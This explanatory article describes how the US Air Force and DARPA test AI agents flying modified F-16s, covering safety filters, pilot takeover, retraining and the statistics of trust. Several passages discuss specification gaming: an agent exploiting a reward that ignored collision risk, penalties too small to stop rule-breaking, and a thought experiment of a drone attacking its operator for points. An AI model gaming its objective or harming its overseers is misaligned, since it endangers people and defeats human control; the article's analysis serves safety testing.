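# Project VENOM: how the US Air Force tests AI pilots and decides whether to trust them

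## What VENOM is and how an F-16 is prepared for an AI pilot

Project VENOM is a joint flight-test programme of the US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research. The name stands for Viper Experimentation and Next-gen Operations Model, and "Viper" is a common nickname for the F-16. The programme has modified ordinary F-16 fighters so that an AI agent can fly them while a test pilot sits in the cockpit. The AI agent is the software, usually a trained neural network, that chooses the aircraft's manoeuvres. The modified jets first flew in June 2026 from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and an AI agent first controlled one in July.

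VENOM lets testers find out, with a human on board, whether AI software can be trusted to fly a jet without one. Defense One's *How Self-Flying F-16s Will Enable Future Fighter Drones* (2023) reports that when Air Force generals presented the project in March 2023, they wanted a single "autonomy engine" that could run on many kinds of aircraft. The software is mainly meant for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which is to supply uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters, and the Air Force does not intend to send F-16s into combat without pilots. At the time, it wanted at least 1,000 CCA jets. Testers must predict the behaviour of software whose rules nobody wrote by hand, as people who work on AI safety must with other learned systems.

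Two squadrons at Eglin share the flying. The 40th Flight Test Squadron does developmental testing, which checks whether equipment works as designed. The 85th Test and Evaluation Squadron does operational testing, which checks whether crews could use it on realistic missions. The squadrons test side by side so that their pilots can compare notes daily, the operational test lead explained in *F-16s to Be Modified for Autonomous Testing* (Brewer and King). The developmental testers have flown most of the early flights. DARPA started VENOM under an older programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), and the Air Force Research Laboratory supplies the deputy programme manager, Terry Wilson.

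### Why the X-62A was not enough

The Air Force already had an F-16 that AI agents could fly, the X-62A VISTA, a one-of-a-kind conversion at Edwards Air Force Base in California. AI agents have flown it since 2022, including in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 under ACE. According to The War Zone's *Six F-16s Getting Autonomous Computer Brains For Combat Drone Trials*, Maj. Gen. Evan Dertien, then commander of the Air Force Test Center, praised the X-62A's "safety wrapper" but said the aircraft lacked sensors.

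*Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, explains that the agent on the X-62A had no sensors to find its opponent and instead relied on data the opposing aircraft supplied about itself, which came to fewer than 100 numbers. A fighter's own sensors can deliver megabits of data per second, and some of it is wrong. Warning receivers report threats that do not exist, radars give ambiguous ranges and speeds, and infrared cameras lose targets that stand out poorly against the sky. If an aircraft loses GPS, the error in its estimated position may grow by 0.8 nautical miles or more each hour. Engineers call a difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use a *distribution shift*, and this one makes an agent's success with perfect data weak evidence of how it would fly with real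 sensors.

The VENOM jets have a modern radar and electronic warning equipment. Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, DARPA's programme manager until July 2026, told Aerospace America that all earlier research on AI in air combat had used "some kind of white card", meaning a simulated substitute for what a pilot really experiences. His description fits the ACE flights but no longer fits the X-62A. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the aircraft had used infrared sensor data to guide itself into intercept positions against a real T-38 jet.

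The number of aircraft needed and the time testing takes were also reasons not to rely on the X-62A alone. A single X-62A cannot fly as a pair, let alone in the four-against-four fights that DARPA plans. According to Search, ACE flights took months of planning across dozens of organisations, and training an agent for them could take years. Victoria Coleman, the Air Force's chief scientist in 2023, expected that having a human on board would let testers load new software sooner than the usual certification process allows.

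### How an agent learns, and why nobody can simply read it

Developers commonly build air-combat agents by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which an algorithm adjusts the agent to earn a higher reward. In Tunnel, a small example from Search's paper, a simulated F-16 has to fly about 1.5 nautical miles down a corridor four wingspans wide. At each time step the agent receives an observation, which in the final version consisted of nine distances to the walls, measured over the last four steps. It responds with an action. The available controls are a pilot's stick, rudder and throttle, and thirteen equations determine how the aircraft moves. If it touches a wall, the run starts again. Over many runs, the training algorithm changes the numbers inside the network, its *weights*, so that actions that led to reward become more likely, without anyone telling the agent how or when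 to bank.

Agents for real air combat are more elaborate. One entrant in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated tournament that DARPA held for ACE, used several networks, each trained for a different part of a fight, and another network that chose among them from moment to moment. It beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 and finished second overall, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021). DARPA has not described the agents on the VENOM jets in that detail. They trained through thousands of hours of simulation and modelling, which is consistent with reinforcement learning but does not prove that it was used.

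People write the instructions in ordinary flight software, so a reviewer can take a requirement ("lower the nose if airspeed falls below this value"), find the lines that carry it out and test each branch. The code that runs a trained network mostly multiplies and adds. The network's behaviour comes from a great many weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement by itself, so a reviewer could read every weight and still not know whether the agent will pull up in time. Testers therefore have to run the agent and watch what it does, but they can cover only a small share of the situations it might meet.

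This affects both *verification*, which means checking that a system meets its specification, and *validation*, which means checking that the specification is what users need. If a specification requires an agent to stay above 5,000 feet in a mock fight, verification would show whether it does, while validation might show that pilots instead needed the agent to leave room for a wingman below. Reinforcement learning makes both harder because the reward stands in for much of the specification, and an agent can score well on it in a way its designers did not want, which researchers call *specification gaming*.

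*Airworthiness* is a narrower term. It means that an authority has formally found an aircraft safe to fly in a stated configuration. An authority could find a VENOM jet airworthy without deciding whether the agent fights well, as long as something other than the agent keeps the agent's commands within safe bounds. This helps explain much of the engineering at Eglin.

### The VENOM Autonomy Kit

Several contractors designed and integrated the added equipment under ACE, according to DARPA (2026). The equipment took just over three years to develop and put into service.

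An F-16 pilot sets thrust by hand, so the kit includes an auto-throttle that lets the agent control thrust as well as the surfaces that turn and pitch the jet. In *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* (April 2025), King described the auto-throttle as a new physical change to the aircraft.

A new interface connects the agent to the flight controls. The F-16 is unstable by design. It does not return to steady flight by itself after a disturbance, so a flight control computer has to keep correcting it. Search repeats a saying that the pilot does not fly the F-16 directly but sends the computer a "request". The agent's commands seem to take the same route, since The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) reports that the flight control computer still handles the control surfaces. This arrangement has a practical basis, as Search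 cites earlier work which found that an agent with direct control of the surfaces is unlikely to succeed.

The interface also reaches the mission systems, the equipment a pilot fights with, such as radar and electronic warfare gear. The X-62A could not offer this access in 2023. In Popular Science's *With VENOM, the Air Force aims to test autonomy on combat F-16s*, the commander of the 40th Flight Test Squadron explained that the jets will generally carry no missiles or ammunition. Most or all weapons use will be simulated.

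Finally, a switch lets the pilot move the jet between human and AI control. This allows what the Air Force calls *human-on-the-loop* testing, in which the machine acts on its own while a human supervises and can stop it.

The designers did all this without changing the F-16's core software, so the evidence from its long record across the fleet still applies. Rewriting that software would have added a great deal of work, because testers would have had to prove again that an unstable aircraft handles safely, even with the agent switched off.

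They cannot apply the old evidence to everything the kit adds. The auto-throttle, the interface and the switch are new, and so is the handover, when the jet may be in a hard turn with the throttle somewhere the pilot did not put it. The old evidence also came from human pilots, and an agent might reverse the stick faster than any pilot would, or combine commands in a sequence no pilot has tried. The flight control computer can keep a turn within the jet's limits, but that turn could still be towards another aircraft.

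### From simulator to first flight

The engineers began testing the agents in 2024, first in simulations that ran faster than real time. The simulated fights were one-against-one and later two-against-two, both within and beyond visual range. Such runs can cheaply expose poor tactics and erratic behaviour, but not errors in the simulator itself, which a learning agent may come to depend on if they raise its score.

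The engineers then ran software-in-the-loop tests to check that the agent's software could connect to and communicate with the aircraft's systems. Faults at this stage tend to be mundane but dangerous, such as a message that arrives late or a number in the wrong units.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real aircraft components run against a simulated flight. Maj. Trent McMullen of the 40th Flight Test Squadron told King the aim was to confirm that the agent's commands cannot "break the aircraft or pilot". The jet had to stay inside its flight envelope, the range of speed, altitude and load within which it can fly safely, whatever commands the agent gave. Testers can check for this kind of hazard without understanding the agent's network, by deliberately sending absurd commands and seeing whether the limits hold. They cannot try every sequence of commands, so some of the confidence has to come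 from inspecting the limits themselves.

The requirement includes the pilot because a manoeuvre that the airframe survives can still injure the person inside. A pilot who is watching rather than flying may get no warning to brace before a hard turn, so the testers also examined how to keep aggressive manoeuvres within what a pilot's body can take.

The modified aircraft then went through months of ground tests. According to *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (King, 2026), these covered the engines, the kit, the test instruments, maintenance checks and overall airworthiness. Ground tests on a real jet can reveal bad wiring or interference between systems, but not how the new parts behave under the loads of flight.

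The June 2026 flights filled that gap and were meant to show that the aircraft worked properly and safely with everything added. The order was important because the pilot is supposed to take over if an agent misbehaves, which won't help if the added equipment keeps the pilot from flying the jet properly.

In July a test pilot took off, gave control to the agent and took it back to land. Svan (2026) reported that the agent flew for most of the flight. The whole chain from network to control surfaces therefore worked in the air. The announcements describe no manoeuvres and give no scores, so they don't show how well the agent flew. Valpiani presented the flights as an advance in "infrastructure".

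### Schedule, money and what comes next

The first three jets reached Eglin in April 2024, and the last of the six arrived on 1 April 2025. That month, officials hoped to have a fully modified aircraft ready to begin testing "possibly within only 18 months" of the first arrivals, or by about October 2025. The first flight came about 26 months after those arrivals. The eight-month gap may overstate the delay, because a jet can be ready for ground tests long before it flies. But the Air Force had also planned a first flight in 2025, according to Shephard's *USAF's F-16 to fly pilotless for first time in 2025* (the word "pilotless" was a mistake), and it missed that date by at least about half a year.

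For fiscal year 2024, the Air Force requested $47.4 million for VENOM research and development and $2.5 million for acquisition support. Military Times' *US Air Force plans self-flying F-16s to test drone wingmen tech* reports that it expected to spend another $17 million to $19 million a year up to 2028, about $120 million in all. Actual spending may differ. DARPA has separately put more than $132 million into Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), the programme that will now use the jets.

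AIR deals with combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft, where each side has only a partial and possibly false picture of the other. According to DARPA's *AIR*, the technical aims are to build fast, accurate models that represent uncertainty and improve as data comes in, and to develop agents that can carry out tactics together in real time under that uncertainty. The work starts on crewed F-16s and then moves to an uncrewed aircraft.

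Valpiani described a syllabus close to a human pilot's. The agents first have to demonstrate basic flying, then dogfighting, then one-against-one fights at increasing distances. In the two-against-two fights that follow, they must also communicate with a wingman and stay out of the wingman's way. The last step is four-against-four combat, where a new human pilot may need one or two years to become proficient. In August 2026, Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* reported that DARPA planned to move from single jets to multi-aircraft tests over the following 12 to 24 months. A month later, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* still described combat beyond visual range as the next step.

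The public accounts leave out most of what an outsider would want to know to judge the agents. They do not include how many flights or hours the agents have flown, how often a pilot had to take over, or what failed on the ground or in the air. They also do not describe the agents' networks or rewards, and DARPA declined to tell Aerospace America which contractors built the agents.

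## Flying with a pilot on board: what the human and the automatic limits can catch

When an AI agent flies a VENOM jet, the test pilot in the cockpit acts as the *safety pilot*, who watches the agent and can take back control at any moment. The same pilot also has to make sure the flight meets its test objectives. In 2024 Lt. Col. Joe Gagnon, then commander of the 85th Test and Evaluation Squadron, told Brewer and King that the pilot could start and stop "specific algorithms" in real time, which suggests that the pilot may be able to shut off part of the software without ending the test. He also promised that a VENOM jet would never fly by itself "without a human component". That promise covers only the test jets. The CCA jets will have nobody on board, so it matters how much of the safety at Eglin comes from the pilot.

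One person may have to do all this work. King describes a test pilot flying solo in the 2026 flights. A solo pilot who looks down to check whether the radar is recording properly can't watch the other aircraft at the same time. For a similar test on another aircraft, the Air Force Research Laboratory planned to split the work between two people. A safety pilot would fly between tests, watch the aircraft and stay ready to take over, while a second crew member would choose each test and switch the agent on and off.

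### How much time a pilot has

In September 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes a video in which the deputy commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School said the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. She did not say whether that was their closing speed, and nothing suggests that they were about to collide. If they had been on a collision course and closing at 1,200 mph, or 1,760 feet per second, they would have met in about 1.1 seconds.

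Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that the best pilot needs "a few tenths of a second" to do something. If the safety pilot takes 0.3 seconds, about 0.84 seconds remain before the jet reaches the meeting point. A jet that then accelerated off its path at 4 g would move about 45 feet in that time, slightly less than the X-62A's length. If the pilot took a full second, the jet would move about one foot. A real jet would move less, because it has to roll and build up load before it changes course. At such ranges, either the pilot has to act before it is clear that anything has gone wrong, or the test plan has to keep the jets apart.

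Kendall's figure was a remark at a public panel rather than a measurement, and it best fits a pilot who already knows what to do. A supervisor must first notice that the agent is making a mistake, and for the first half-second a mistake may look just like a good aggressive turn. According to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022), a pilot might also be distracted by the agent's behaviour during a test, be overloaded, fixate on a target, become disoriented or black out under high g. This list comes from a hazard analysis and gives no rates. People also tend to check a machine less closely once it has worked well for a while, so pilots may pay less attention as the agent becomes more reliable.

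Kendall said that a human could watch over the AI in combat, but "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose". A test pilot can stop the agent whenever in doubt because losing a mock fight does little harm, but stopping it in combat could lead to the loss of the aircraft. Even a perfect record of timely takeovers at Eglin would therefore provide little evidence about whether a supervisor could safely step in during a war.

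People who work on AI safety argue more generally that an off switch gives little protection when a system acts faster than its supervisor can understand what it is doing, so people have to set limits in advance that apply automatically. The closing-time example supports this for sudden dangers but not for slow ones, because a pilot has plenty of time to notice an agent that drifts towards the edge of the test range or has flown badly for several minutes.

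### Four layers of protection

Engineers address the sudden dangers with *run time assurance*, in which a separate, simpler system monitors the agent in flight and overrides commands that would break a safety limit. Hobbs and colleagues worked out how this could work in a planned test called "Have Leash", in which a neural network would fly either the X-62A or a specially equipped Learjet into formation with a crewed lead aircraft.

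The network receives the positions and motion of both aircraft and produces a command for pitch, roll, yaw and speed. A safety filter then checks whether the command would bring the jet too close to the lead aircraft or take it out of its permitted airspace. The filter passes a safe command on unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe command. It finds this by minimising the squared difference ‖u_desired − u‖², where u_desired is the network's command, over all commands u that respect the limits.

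The filter has to act before the jet reaches a limit. An aircraft that is exactly at the minimum distance from its neighbour and closing fast hasn't broken the limit yet, but it can no longer avoid doing so. The filter must therefore keep the jet in states from which it can still avoid a violation, which are only some of the states that are safe at that moment.

An envelope monitor backs up the filter by tracking quantities such as speed, roll rate and load. If one of them passes its limit, the monitor switches off the experiment and gives control to the safety pilot. The X-62A's monitor is set to a smaller flight envelope than the jet's full one, so that the pilot has room to recover. The filter's limits have to fit inside the monitor's, or the filter's corrections could end the test.

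The safety pilot can take over at any time and also watches for hazards the other safety layers don't cover. For example, the Have Leash filter doesn't model jet wash, the turbulent air behind an aircraft that can make a following jet lose control. Hobbs and colleagues leave it to the pilot to watch for this.

They then looked for *unsafe control actions*, meaning commands that could be dangerous if given, not given, given at the wrong time or continued for too long. In one, the safety pilot becomes distracted or loses sight of the lead aircraft and takes control too late to prevent a collision. From this they derived a requirement that the pilot should end the test when distracted or when the lead aircraft has been out of sight for too long. The requirement is sensible for lost sight, which a pilot will usually notice, but weaker for distraction, because distracted people have trouble noticing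 that they are distracted.

Another unsafe control action can occur without human error in the air. The filter calculates a safe speed in feet per second but sends it to a component that expects knots. A command for 500 feet per second, about 296 knots, would then become a command for 500 knots. The filter's output is therefore required to match the units and format that the receiving component expects. Engineers can check this completely on the ground, but they can't do the same for a pilot's attention.

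The four layers are not fully independent, because the network, the filter and the envelope monitor all use data from the aircraft's sensors. One faulty sensor could give all three wrong data. The pilot can also look out of the window, and Hobbs and colleagues require the safety pilot to compare the instruments with what is visible outside. An uncrewed jet would need some other independent source of information, which a second copy of the same software would not provide.

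The public accounts of VENOM do not describe a set of layers like the X-62A's. The hardware-in-the-loop tests that King described imply some kind of automatic limits. But the X-62A's envelope monitor is part of a simulation system that ordinary F-16s lack, so VENOM's limits must come from the added equipment or the F-16's own flight control computer.

### The Guardrails flights

The best public flight evidence on such a filter also comes from the X-62A. In September 2024, engineers and the Air Force Test Pilot School flew a system called Guardrails on the aircraft and completed 14 planned tests in five flights. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

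Guardrails does not search for the nearest safe command, as the Have Leash filter would. It mixes the incoming command with a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of up to 180 degrees away from trouble:

u = (1 − λ)·u_desired + λ·u_backup, where λ = e^(−β·max(0, h))

Here u_desired is what the pilot or agent asks for, u_backup is what the backup manoeuvre requires, and h is a safety margin. To find h, the computer simulates the backup turn from the jet's current position, takes the smallest margin along the way, and checks that the jet could finish the turn. Because h is a forecast, it can be small even when the jet is far from a boundary, if the jet is heading there fast. The number β sets how late and how sharply the backup takes over.

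In an example with illustrative roll rates, β = 1 and a pilot commands a roll towards a boundary at 40 degrees per second while the backup commands 20 degrees per second the other way.

| Margin h | Backup's share λ | Resulting roll |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 37 degrees per second towards the boundary |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 10 degrees per second towards the boundary |
| 0 | 1 | 20 degrees per second away from it |

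In the altitude test, the jet had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then descend through the floor, but the jet stayed within both limits. λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control, and λ fell quickly once the pilot turned back towards the middle of the range. In another test, the pilot flew at a *geofence*, a virtual boundary at the edge of the permitted airspace. Guardrails turned the jet to fly alongside the boundary and held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot kept trying to roll across. The longest experiment lasted ten minutes and combined a geofence, an altitude floor and load limits, which the pilot tried to breach several times.

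Guardrails enforced the load limits of 0.2 and 4 g by simply cutting off any request outside that range instead of blending it with the backup. The measured load still went past the limits by fractions of a g, because the real jet's response is more complicated than the engineers' model. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, which is fair for limits meant to keep a pilot comfortable and conscious. If the limit had been the load at which a wing fails, a small overshoot would have mattered a great deal, and the engineers would have needed the extra margin they suggest as one remedy.

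The flights also showed a tradeoff between safety and the pilot's control. When the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, the jet bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. A more forceful backup would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control. Guardrails also began to act well before the jet reached the floor. In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly, and Guardrails had no way to control its speed.

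Guardrails comes with a mathematical proof that the aircraft will stay within its limits, but the proof uses a simplified model of the aircraft. The model treats the jet as a single point, ignores wind and changes in airspeed, and assumes that the jet always moves in the direction its nose points. The flights are evidence that the altitude and position limits can hold on a real jet despite these simplifications, at least in the conditions of two weeks over the California desert.

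A human pilot, not an AI agent, challenged the limits in every test. The proof applies whether the commands come from a person or a network, but it assumes that they do not jump when the aircraft's state changes only slightly. A single smooth network meets this condition, but an agent that switches between several networks, as one AlphaDogfight entrant did, may not. An agent might also challenge the limits in ways a human would not think of. The pilot mostly pulled or rolled hard towards a boundary, whereas an agent might alternate its commands many times a second and excite the parts of the jet's response that the model leaves out. Testers could check this with fairly little effort by training an agent to break the limits, first in simulation and then in flight.

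### What a filter cannot judge

The argument for safety filters is that engineers can limit what an aircraft does without understanding the network that flies it. The Guardrails flights support that argument well for altitude and position. A reviewer needs to examine only the filter, the aircraft model and the sensors, and people wrote the filter and the model by hand.

The case is weaker for collisions, the danger in the 1.1-second example. Guardrails did not try to avoid other aircraft in these flights, and Singletary and colleagues leave that for later work. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) designed a filter that both avoids collisions and enforces geofences, but they tested it only in simulation. Their proof also assumes that the aircraft can carry out every command the filter produces,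 so the guarantee no longer holds if engineers simply cap the commands at what a real jet can do. Guardrails largely avoids this problem because it builds its forecast from a turn the jet can fly.

Another aircraft also has its own pilot or agent. The Have Leash analysis assumes that the lead aircraft flies a planned manoeuvre with only small deviations, by day, in clear weather and with no opponent. In a dogfight, the opponent tries to be unpredictable. A filter that allowed for every turn the opponent might make would have to keep the jets so far apart that there might be little dogfighting left to test.

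Filters cannot catch poor tactics or wrong targets, because a filter needs a quantity that the aircraft can measure and a boundary that someone can write down beforehand. An agent could lose every engagement or pursue the wrong aircraft while staying within its altitude limits. Some weapons rules are partly geometric. According to DefenseScoop, the X-62A team tested whether agents kept to weapons engagement zones and "clear avenues of fire". A filter could block a simulated shot when a friendly aircraft is in the way, but only if something else has correctly identified which aircraft are friendly. That identification is one of the hard problems in air combat, and limits on altitude or load do not help with it.

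### How the pilot's presence narrows the test

A pilot on board lets engineers fly an agent that nobody yet trusts, but restricts the agent to manoeuvres the pilot can survive. Hobbs and colleagues note that a filter for an aircraft that will eventually fly uncrewed needs to respect the pilot's physical limits only during flight tests. If engineers then remove those limits, the agent will be able to fly manoeuvres that no one tested with a pilot aboard, so the move from the test aircraft to the uncrewed one would create a distribution shift.

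Physical stress can also slow the pilot's takeover, which is the last layer of protection. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case in which the agent causes this much stress while staying within every limit. They ask the pilot to end the test early if this seems likely.

When a pilot or safety filter intervenes, it can be hard to tell whether the agent would have failed on its own. If a pilot takes over because the jet is descending too fast, testers don't learn whether the agent was about to pull up. They might record a dangerous failure that would never have happened, or dismiss a real one because they think the pilot was overcautious. Similarly, the jet's path may look safe because a safety filter corrected the agent dozens of times. An agent that depends on those corrections could fail on an aircraft with a different filter.

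Testers can recover much of this information from good records. Hobbs and colleagues require the aircraft to store the network's inputs and outputs, the filter's inputs and outputs, and whether the filter was active. Testers can then compare the agent's commands with what the aircraft did, and count how often the filter intervened. They could also run the agent in a simulator from the moment a pilot took over, though the result would be only as accurate as the simulator. The Have Leash plan also includes flights with some networks trained with the filter and others trained without it, which could help reveal whether an agent has come to rely on the filter.

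Officials said that the safety pilots did not have to take over during the X-62A dogfights. This is mildly good news about those agents, but it would be more informative if we also knew how often the filter intervened and how many near misses there were. A pilot may reasonably let a bad decision continue when there is still a large safety margin.

### Trust and trustworthiness

*AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reported that on 2 May 2024 Kendall rode in the front seat of the X-62A while AI flew it at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet. This public display was good evidence of *trust*, a person's willingness to rely on a system. But such a ride is very weak evidence of *trustworthiness*, which is how well the system deserves that trust, because even if an agent did something dangerous on one flight in every hundred, a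 passenger would still have a 99% chance of a flight without trouble.

Too much trust can lead a safety pilot to take over too late. With too little, the pilot stops tests that were going well. Hobbs and colleagues treat that as a failure too, because the test has to be flown again, which exposes people to more risk. Their remedy is to brief pilots before every test on the limits of the filter and the envelope monitor. Knowing when the automatic protection begins and what it leaves out helps pilots judge whether to wait or take over.

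No measurements of pilots' trust from the ACE flights on the X-62A appear to be public. If DARPA released them, they would be most useful alongside the agents' error rates, because a rise in trust is good news only if the agents have also improved. When DARPA announced the first AI-controlled VENOM flights in July 2026, Valpiani said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far it deserves trust in the confusion of real warfare.

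## Changing the software between flights: which evidence survives an update

A safety pilot's observations from one flight apply to the version of the agent that flew. If engineers retrain the agent overnight, a different system flies the next morning, and testers have to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applies. Engineers updated agents this way on the X-62A, and DARPA wants VENOM to support similarly "rapid" development.

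### The ACE campaign on the X-62A

DARPA first planned to move ACE's agents from simulation to small drones, then to full-size jets. It skipped the drones once the X-62A was available. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, estimated that this saved a year or more. Skipping the drones also removed a stage in which a mistake would have put only a drone at risk, so the program relied more on the X-62A's safety pilots and automatic limits.

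AI agents first flew the X-62A in early December 2022. Three companies (EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI) and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each brought their own software, and over several days the agents used simulated weapons against simulated opponents. Hefron reported no major problems. He mentioned "some differences" from the simulations but did not say what they were.

Engineers retrained the agents daily, updated the flight control software overnight and flew the result in the morning, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Valpiani, who then ran the Air Force Test Pilot School, said in Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) that the team had even uploaded software while the jet was waiting to take off. In the air, the crew could switch between versions of the same agent from one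 mock fight to the next.

Kohler (2024) reported in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team had flown 21 times and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software by September 2023. That averages almost 4,800 lines per flight. The line count is a poor measure of how much the agents changed, because retraining can alter every weight in a network without changing any code.

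In the September 2023 dogfights, the X-62A began by defending, then attacked, and finally flew nose-to-nose passes. This order let the team watch an agent in less dangerous fights first. But it only makes the last step safer if the agent flying that step behaves much like the one that passed the earlier steps, and daily retraining makes that harder to assume.

The two pilots on board did not have to take over in the dogfights. Hefron said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that pilots had never had to do so in the earlier flights either. Valpiani told reporters that the agents broke none of the training rules that keep mock combat safe. The Debrief also quotes him crediting the X-62A's own safety features with allowing the team to take "elevated technical risk".

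Officials would not say who won. Hefron told reporters that the win-loss ratio was secret for national security reasons and that asking who won missed much of the tests' purpose. In May 2024, after about two dozen more such flights, *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) reported that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots, but did not say which versions or how often.

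The announcements also leave out how many dogfights took place, how many versions flew and how the flights differed from simulation. The count of 21 flights is ambiguous too. Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 before the dogfights, while DefenseScoop gives the Pentagon's figure as 21 up to and including September 2023. The agents have flown a good deal more since then. By September 2026, Aviation Week was describing AI mock dogfights within visual range as routine, but outsiders still have no record of the flights and failures.

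### What the simulated champion had not learned

The agents that won in simulation could not go straight into a real jet. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2020 tournament that came before ACE. Eight teams entered agents, and the winner, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0 while he flew in a virtual-reality headset. Heron's agent usually won at the *merge*, the moment when the two jets first pass each other, by shooting at its opponent from the front. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, which had entered its own agent, noted that fighter pilots do not typically take such shots.

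The scoring helps explain these tactics. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, an agent did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

(3,000 − d) / 2,500

so an agent scored twice as fast at 500 feet as at 1,750. The simulator's reward counted only damage dealt. An agent lost if it descended below 1,000 feet, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from charging at another aircraft. In the air, such a charge risks killing both pilots. Valpiani pointed out that F-16 and F/A-18 pilots have had dozens of midair collisions over the past few decades.

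The agent that beat the human pilot had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe, as The Washington Times (2024) reported from a DARPA video. Hefron said the early simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. The agent also had perfect information about its opponent's position, which made accurate shooting much easier.

This is a mild case of specification gaming. Heron's agent did very well on the stated objective with tactics that would be unacceptable on a training flight. But the organisers wanted to find out whether AI could learn to dogfight at all and left out most of the safety rules, so the agent did not discover a loophole they had tried to close. The case is better evidence that an agent won't learn a rule missing from its training than that agents find clever ways around rules. Col. Tucker Hamilton's much-repeated 2023 story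 about a drone that attacks its operator to score more points was a thought experiment, not a test.

Designers can also cause specification gaming when they try to help an agent learn. An untrained agent almost never points its nose at an opponent, so it may never earn a reward to learn from. Many designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, such as points for getting closer, a practice called *reward shaping*. DeMay and colleagues warn that this tends to encourage unintended behaviour. Where they could, they instead started their agents on easier tasks and gradually built up to the full fight.

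Before the live flights, the ACE team trained the agents to follow safety rules and tested whether they followed them. The rules covered the flight envelope, collisions with aircraft and the ground, and the conduct of mock combat. The public accounts do not describe the training method, but a common one is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks a rule. Hobbs and colleagues require either such penalties or a safety filter that runs during training.

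The size of the penalty strongly affects what the agent learns. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for a win and loses 0.2 for passing within 500 feet of its opponent. If breaking the rule raises its chance of winning from 50% to 80%, it gains 0.3 points on average and loses 0.2, so training will push it towards breaking the rule. A penalty of 0.5 would reverse this. A very large penalty might teach the agent to avoid the fight altogether.

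Penalizing violations during training makes them rarer in the situations the agent trained on, but doesn't rule them out elsewhere. The Pentagon acknowledged that the team did this work "in advance of formal verification methods", meaning the team had tests of compliance but no proof. Retraining can also weaken habits the agent learned earlier, so after each round testers have to check again that it follows the rules.

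### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of failing on every flight, and that the flights are independent. The chance of n flights without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians take as the 95% upper bound the value of p at which a clean record this long would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
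|---|---|
| 1 flight | 95% per flight |
| 21 flights | 13% per flight |
| 1,000 simulated runs of one scenario | 0.3% per run |

Even if the safety pilot never had to take over during the 21 ACE flights, the record would still be compatible with an agent that needs a takeover on one flight in eight. The agents may have been far better than that, but 21 flights are too few to show it. Each flight contained several tests, so counting fights separately would give a lower possible takeover rate per fight. But fights on the same day share weather, aircraft and software, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials would.

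Testers need far more flying to rule out rare accidents. They would need about 300,000 flight hours without a loss to show that an agent would lose fewer than one aircraft per 100,000 hours. If the six VENOM jets each flew 250 hours a year, this would take 200 years. One loss would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours. With the same six jets, testers could show a rate below one loss per 1,000 hours in two years.

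Hobbs and colleagues make a much larger claim, that traditional verification of an autonomous control system may take "hundreds of billions of hours" of testing. They cite *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which is about self-driving cars and measures testing in miles, not hours. It concluded that cars would need to be driven hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries.

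*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains their method, which was much like the one above. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. At an average of 30 miles per hour, even 300 billion miles would take 10 billion hours, not hundreds of billions. The figure in the hazard analysis therefore has the wrong unit and concerns a different kind of vehicle, so it can't serve as an estimate for fighters. The hazard analysis's conclusion still holds, because 300,000 hours is already far more than six test jets can fly.

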